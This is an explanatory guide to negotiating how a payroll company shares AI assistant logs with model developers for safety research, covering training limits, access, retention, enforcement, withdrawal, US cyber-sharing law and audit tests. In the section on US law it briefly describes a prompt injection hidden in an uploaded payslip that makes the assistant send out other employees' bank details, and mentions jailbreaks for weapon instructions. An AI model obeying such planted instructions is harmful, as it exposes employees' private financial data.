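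Some filters described as "classifiers" are language models trained to answer yes or no, and they may memorise text even if they never output it. The risk of exposing that text depends on whether the model can output text in use and who can get a copy of its weights.

A stronger clause would read roughly as follows:

- The developer may use the logs to test any fraud filter and set its threshold.
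- It may train the named fraud filter on them only with separate written permission. In use, that filter must return only a score or a label, and its weights must stay inside the company.
- It may not train any other model on the logs, or on summaries, labels or invented examples made from them.

The payroll company should withhold the separate permission at first. Fifty logs are enough to explain a common mistake but probably too few to train an effective filter, so refusing does little harm to the research.

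### Who may open them

Anthropic's confidentiality clause allows it to share customer information with "employees, agents, and advisors that have a need to know". In a large company, that could be hundreds of people. The payroll company should ask Anthropic to limit access to a list of at most five researchers, give notice before adding anyone, and exclude sales staff and the people who suspend accounts.

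Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* described a stricter system for its Azure OpenAI service. Reviewers could open prompts only on secure workstations after a manager approved each request for access, and reviewers for European deployments worked in Europe. Research on fifty logs could easily meet that standard, because nobody needs to open them urgently.

Outside evaluators can check a developer's conclusions, but a clause that allows sharing with "trusted partners" lets the developer alone choose them. The company should instead approve each organisation by name. Evaluators should work inside the developer's restricted workspace and accept the same limits on use, deletion and enforcement. Otherwise, an evaluator could report a customer that the developer had promised not to report. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) is a useful model for passing duties on, as it requires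 OpenAI's subcontractors to apply its safeguards to every system, person and process that handles confidential data.

The developer should also be liable for an evaluator's mistakes, since the payroll company has no contract with the evaluator. If another company buys the developer, sharing should pause until the payroll company agrees to continue. Anthropic's standard terms let it transfer the contract in such a sale without asking the customer.

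A promise to keep "appropriate access logs" is hard to check. A useful access record identifies the person or program, the time, the log's number, the action and the approved purpose. It has to include searches, exports and automated jobs, because a program can copy all fifty logs without anyone opening one. The people reading the logs shouldn't be able to edit the record, and the payroll company should receive a copy every month.

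### Deletion, leaks and court demands

Developers often ask to keep data "as long as necessary", which lets them decide when to delete it. Reading fifty logs takes a few days, and rerunning a filter takes less, so a 90-day limit is generous. The limit matters more as batches accumulate. If the company sends fifty logs a month, a developer that deletes each batch after 90 days holds about 150 at any time, while one that keeps them for two years eventually holds 1,200. A hacker could steal any logs the developer still holds, or a court could demand them. The deadline should also cover excerpts that researchers have pasted into their notes.

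A breach clause often requires notice "without undue delay" after the developer confirms a breach, but confirmation can take weeks. The payroll company should ask for notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, with the ID numbers of the affected logs, because only it can match the labels to names and warn people like Maria. If the breach puts people at risk, European law generally gives a controller 72 hours from learning of it to tell the regulator. The clause should also cover a curious employee who opens a log without permission, since some contracts treat only outside attacks as breaches.

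Under its standard terms, Anthropic must promptly notify the customer of a court demand for disclosure unless the law expressly prohibits it, and must cooperate fully with the customer's efforts to narrow the disclosure. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires only reasonable efforts to notify the customer. The payroll company should ask for Anthropic's version, with a deadline of two working days for notice and a promise to seek a confidentiality order and disclose as little as possible.

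The New York Times case showed that a court can also stop a developer from deleting logs. If that happens, the developer should move the donated logs to storage that its researchers can't open, so that the order doesn't extend the research. It should then delete the logs within 30 days after the order ends.

### Who pays, and who checks

For donated logs, the parties should reverse the usual indemnity so that each pays for the risk it can control. The payroll company should pay for claims that arise because it sent something on the exclusion list, and the developer should pay for claims that arise from storing or using the logs, even if the developer was not careless.

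The limit on liability also shouldn't depend on fees. If the payroll company in the earlier example moved its assistant to the cheaper model, its bill would fall from $9,000 to $4,200 a month, and a cap of 12 months' fees would fall from $108,000 to $50,400, although the payslips would be just as sensitive. Free tokens would lower the cap too. A fixed limit, such as $1 million for each side, would be easier to insure. A developer that finds this too much to risk for fifty logs can run its tests in the customer's storage and take no copies.

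Anthropic limits its liability for beta products to $1,000, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes liability for them. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is still in beta, so a customer that donates logs through it should make sure that the beta limit doesn't apply to those logs.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers request its latest independent audit report once a year. That report would cover OpenAI's security controls in general, so it wouldn't show a customer who had opened log 17. The payroll company needs the right to compare the access record with the list of approved researchers every quarter, search research datasets for its logs, and send an independent auditor if something doesn't match. Both developers' terms send most disputes to arbitration but let a customer ask a court to stop a misuse of its data. The amendment should preserve that right, because compensation after a leak wouldn't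 make the payslips private again.

### Using donated logs against the customer

Suppose a researcher opens an alert that the payroll company's reviewers dismissed as a false alarm and finds that someone really was stealing wages. Or suppose the log shows the company's own software breaking the developer's usage rules. May the developer suspend or report the company?

The standard terms would probably allow a suspension. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes a customer or its users are breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also permits suspension for violations, after which OpenAI may share information about abusive content where necessary to protect others.

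A payroll company that loses access to its AI assistant the day before payday could also lose clients. Its lawyers would sensibly advise against donating any log that looked doubtful, but researchers often learn the most from borderline logs. Because sharing is voluntary, the company could follow that advice without breaking any rule, and the developer would not know which logs were missing.

American aviation handles a similar problem by having pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. The US law on sharing information about cyberattacks offers narrower protection. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* bars state and local governments from using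 information they receive this way to regulate a company's lawful activity.

But a complete ban on enforcement would go too far. US law requires developers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, whatever they have promised a customer. A researcher who reads a credible plan to kill someone shouldn't have to check the contract before calling the police. And a dishonest customer could donate its most incriminating logs to stop the developer from using them against it.

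If the developer's ordinary abuse monitoring finds the theft, the developer can act against the dishonest customer on that evidence, even if the customer has donated the same log. It just can't use the research copy. To show that its evidence is independent, the developer should record when its monitoring first flagged the case and keep its enforcement staff out of the research workspace.

A customer deserves more protection from penalties over donated logs that its own staff have already read. If the payroll company's security team has reviewed a log, letting the developer punish the company over it adds little safety, because the people best placed to stop a theft have already looked. If a company shares all its traffic unread, a researcher may be the first person to notice a crime, so there is a better case for letting the developer act. It would therefore be reckless to extend the broad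 immunity that suits fifty reviewed logs to a million unread ones.

For the payroll project, the developer should agree not to suspend, penalise or report the company or its users because of a donated log, unless the law requires a report or there is credible evidence of a serious threat to someone's life, the sexual abuse of a child or an attempt to cause mass casualties. Two senior people from outside the research and enforcement teams should decide whether to act on such evidence. They should disclose only the relevant log, and tell the payroll company unless doing so would be illegal or dangerous.

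Wage theft isn't on that list, which is uncomfortable because losing a month's pay is serious for a baker. But the payroll company, unlike the developer, can stop the payment. The researcher should tell the company's security contact within one working day, and the contact should reply within two working days, explaining what the company has done. If the evidence implicates the contact or the company's managers, the two senior people should be free to go to the police instead.

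Research may still affect the company indirectly. The developer might learn about a new scheme from the donated logs and improve its filter, which later catches someone at the payroll company. This is a fair use of the research because the filter works the same way for every customer. A rule that singled out the payroll company because of its donated logs would break the promise.

### What withdrawal can undo

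Suppose the payroll company sends four monthly batches and withdraws a month after the last one. The developer has received 200 logs and, with a 90-day retention limit, should still hold about 100. The payroll company may want the developer to stop collecting logs, delete the ones it has and undo whatever it did with them. Some of these requests are much harder to meet than others, and a clause that lets the customer "withdraw at any time" may cover only the easiest, which is to stop collecting logs.

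Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers leave their sharing programmes at any time. Stopping new transfers takes a day at most. The agreement should also provide that leaving cancels any batch still in the two-week waiting period.

Deleting stored logs is more complicated. The two-year storage period in Anthropic's Development Partner Program seems to conflict with its commercial terms, which require the company to destroy a customer's confidential information promptly on request, except for backups and copies it keeps to comply with the law. A customer could argue that this duty still applies, because the Development Partner clause itself contains no retention period. OpenAI's help article on sharing doesn't mention deleting data already shared. A better clause would give the developer 14 days to delete every copy, including those held by outside evaluators, and 60 days to clear its backups.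 A senior employee should then confirm the deletion in writing, listing each log by number.

When a customer withdraws, some of its logs will already be in a test dataset, and deleting them can change the test score. Suppose the developer tests its new filter on 400 old false alarms, 100 of them from the payroll company. The filter clears 240, or 60%, including 90 of the company's. Without the company's logs, the same filter clears 150 of 300, or 50%. The researchers should delete the logs but keep the published totals, so that customers can't erase an unwelcome result by withdrawing. They should also note that they can no longer repeat the original test.

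A developer can remove the logs' influence from a small classifier by retraining it without them. If it splits its training data into ten parts from the start, trains a classifier on each and averages their scores, it has to retrain only the classifiers that used the withdrawn logs. If the agreement requires this only "where technically feasible", the developer can decide that it isn't. The payroll company should instead ask for a 90-day deadline for replacing the classifier. The developer can keep using the old classifier until then, because switching off a fraud filter might expose people to theft. It should also recalculate any threshold it set using the logs.

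The agreement should require the developer to list, from the first transfer, which logs went into each dataset and each version of a classifier. Without that list, the developer can't know what to retrain. The list would also let the developer act when one employee objects. If Maria asks for her log to be removed, the payroll company finds the log's number and the developer follows the same steps.

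Retraining a general model from scratch to remove 100 logs would cost far too much. Engineers can adjust the model to stop it repeating particular text, but they can't easily show that no trace of the text remains. Other models may also have already learned from the model's answers.

Regulators have sometimes required a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. The payroll company, a customer paying $108,000 a year, has no such power, and no developer is likely to agree to withdraw its main model because a few payslips were used to train it. The payroll company therefore has to rely on keeping its logs out of general training. The developer should store them where its training systems can't read them, and tell the company at once if that separation fails.

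### Does US law protect the company that shares?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from lawsuits when they share certain information about cyberattacks. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a case against a private company for sharing that follows the Act's rules. A payroll company that donates its logs might hope the Act covers them.

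As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December. The stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended it from 30 September, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, confirmed that the protections last until 11 December. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't. Senator Rand Paul, who leads the relevant committee, wants limits on the federal cybersecurity agency in return for his support.

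The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators". According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a software vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The threat must involve an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a computer system or the information in it.

Some payroll logs could qualify. If a thief hid instructions in an uploaded payslip to make the assistant send out other people's bank details, the hidden text would describe a method of attack. A log of someone using a stolen password to change bank accounts might also count. The Act probably doesn't cover the fifty false alarms, because an honest clerk's request isn't a threat. The Act would also be hard to apply to a trick that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, because the filter the trick defeats doesn't protect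 a computer system. A study of how often the assistant invents tax deductions has no cybersecurity purpose.

Even when a log shows a real attack, the Act covers only the information needed to describe it. The company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, or use software designed to do so. In the payslip attack, it could share the hidden instructions but would have to remove Maria's salary. The recipient must obey any lawful limits the company puts on the information, so the contract's restrictions would still apply. The Act doesn't require a company to warn anyone or act on what it receives, which is another reason to put the serious-harm exception in the contract. The Act also doesn't exempt anyone from European law.

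The Act has lapsed twice recently, which is another reason not to rely on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) dates the first lapse from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and the second to several days after 30 January 2026. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the renewal of 3 February applied retroactively from the first lapse. Companies that had shared information during the gaps were lucky, since Congress did not have to make the renewal retroactive. The payroll agreement should work without the Act and treat its protection as an extra benefit for the occasional log that shows an attack.

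### A term sheet for the payroll company

The parties can agree on one page before their lawyers write the full contract. The dollar limit is a starting point for negotiation.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does the fraud filter flag legitimate bulk changes of bank details? |
| Logs | Up to 50 cleaned false alarms a month, drawn at random, with staff verdicts and a count of withheld logs |
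| Permission | Each employer has agreed; employees have had notice and time to object |
| Duration | One trial batch, then monthly batches until six months after signing; renewal needs new signatures |
| Use | Reading, labelling, testing filters and setting thresholds |
| Training | None; the company may later allow it for the named fraud filter only |
| Readers | Up to five named researchers; outside evaluators only with written approval |
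| Access record | Every action by a person or program; monthly copy to the company |
| Retention | 90 days per batch; backups cleared within another 60 |
| Suspected breach | Notice within 24 hours, listing the logs involved |
| Court demand | Notice within two working days unless the law forbids it; smallest possible disclosure |
| Enforcement | No action based on donated logs, except for legally required reports and the listed serious harms |
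| Withdrawal | Transfers stop the same day; logs deleted in 14 days; any classifier trained on them replaced in 90 |
| Liability | Each side pays for the risks it controls, up to $1 million |
| Payment | About $670 a month for staff time, whatever the logs show |
| Checks | Quarterly review; independent audit if something doesn't match |
| Priority | This amendment overrides the standard terms and later online updates |

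### Tests that would reveal a breach

The payroll company should begin by checking the access record. An entry is suspicious if the person isn't on the list, no approved purpose matches it, or its date falls after the deletion deadline. The developer should have to explain any such entry within five working days, and any it can't explain should count as a breach. A record can also look clean because the recording system is broken, so once a quarter the company should ask a researcher to open a particular log at an agreed time, then check that the entry appears.

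To test deletion, the company can keep a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code calculated from its text. After the deadline, the developer searches its research datasets for these fingerprints while an auditor watches. A match means the developer still has a log it should have deleted. A fingerprint will not match if even one character of the log has changed, so the auditor should also search for a few distinctive phrases from the logs.

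The company can also add one log to each batch about an invented employee, whose email address works but appears nowhere else. If an email arrives there, someone has probably leaked or misused that batch. Using a different address in each outside evaluator's copy would help show whose copy it was. The company should tell the developer that every batch contains an invented log, and should identify that log before the researchers publish any totals.

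If the invented log includes a random ten-digit account number, the company can also check for forbidden training. It gives the developer's newest general model the beginning of the log and asks the model to continue. The chance of guessing the number is one in ten billion, so producing it would be very strong evidence that the model was trained on the log. A wrong number would be weak evidence that it wasn't, because models rarely repeat text that appeared only once in their training data. The company must keep the invented log out of its ordinary traffic, or it won't know which copy the model was trained on.

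The enforcement promise is the hardest to check, because a developer can suspend an account without explaining how it found the evidence. The shifted dates in the cleaned logs may reveal the source. If a suspension letter accuses a clerk of changing forty bank accounts on 9 March, but the real request arrived on 20 February, the developer took its evidence from the research copy.
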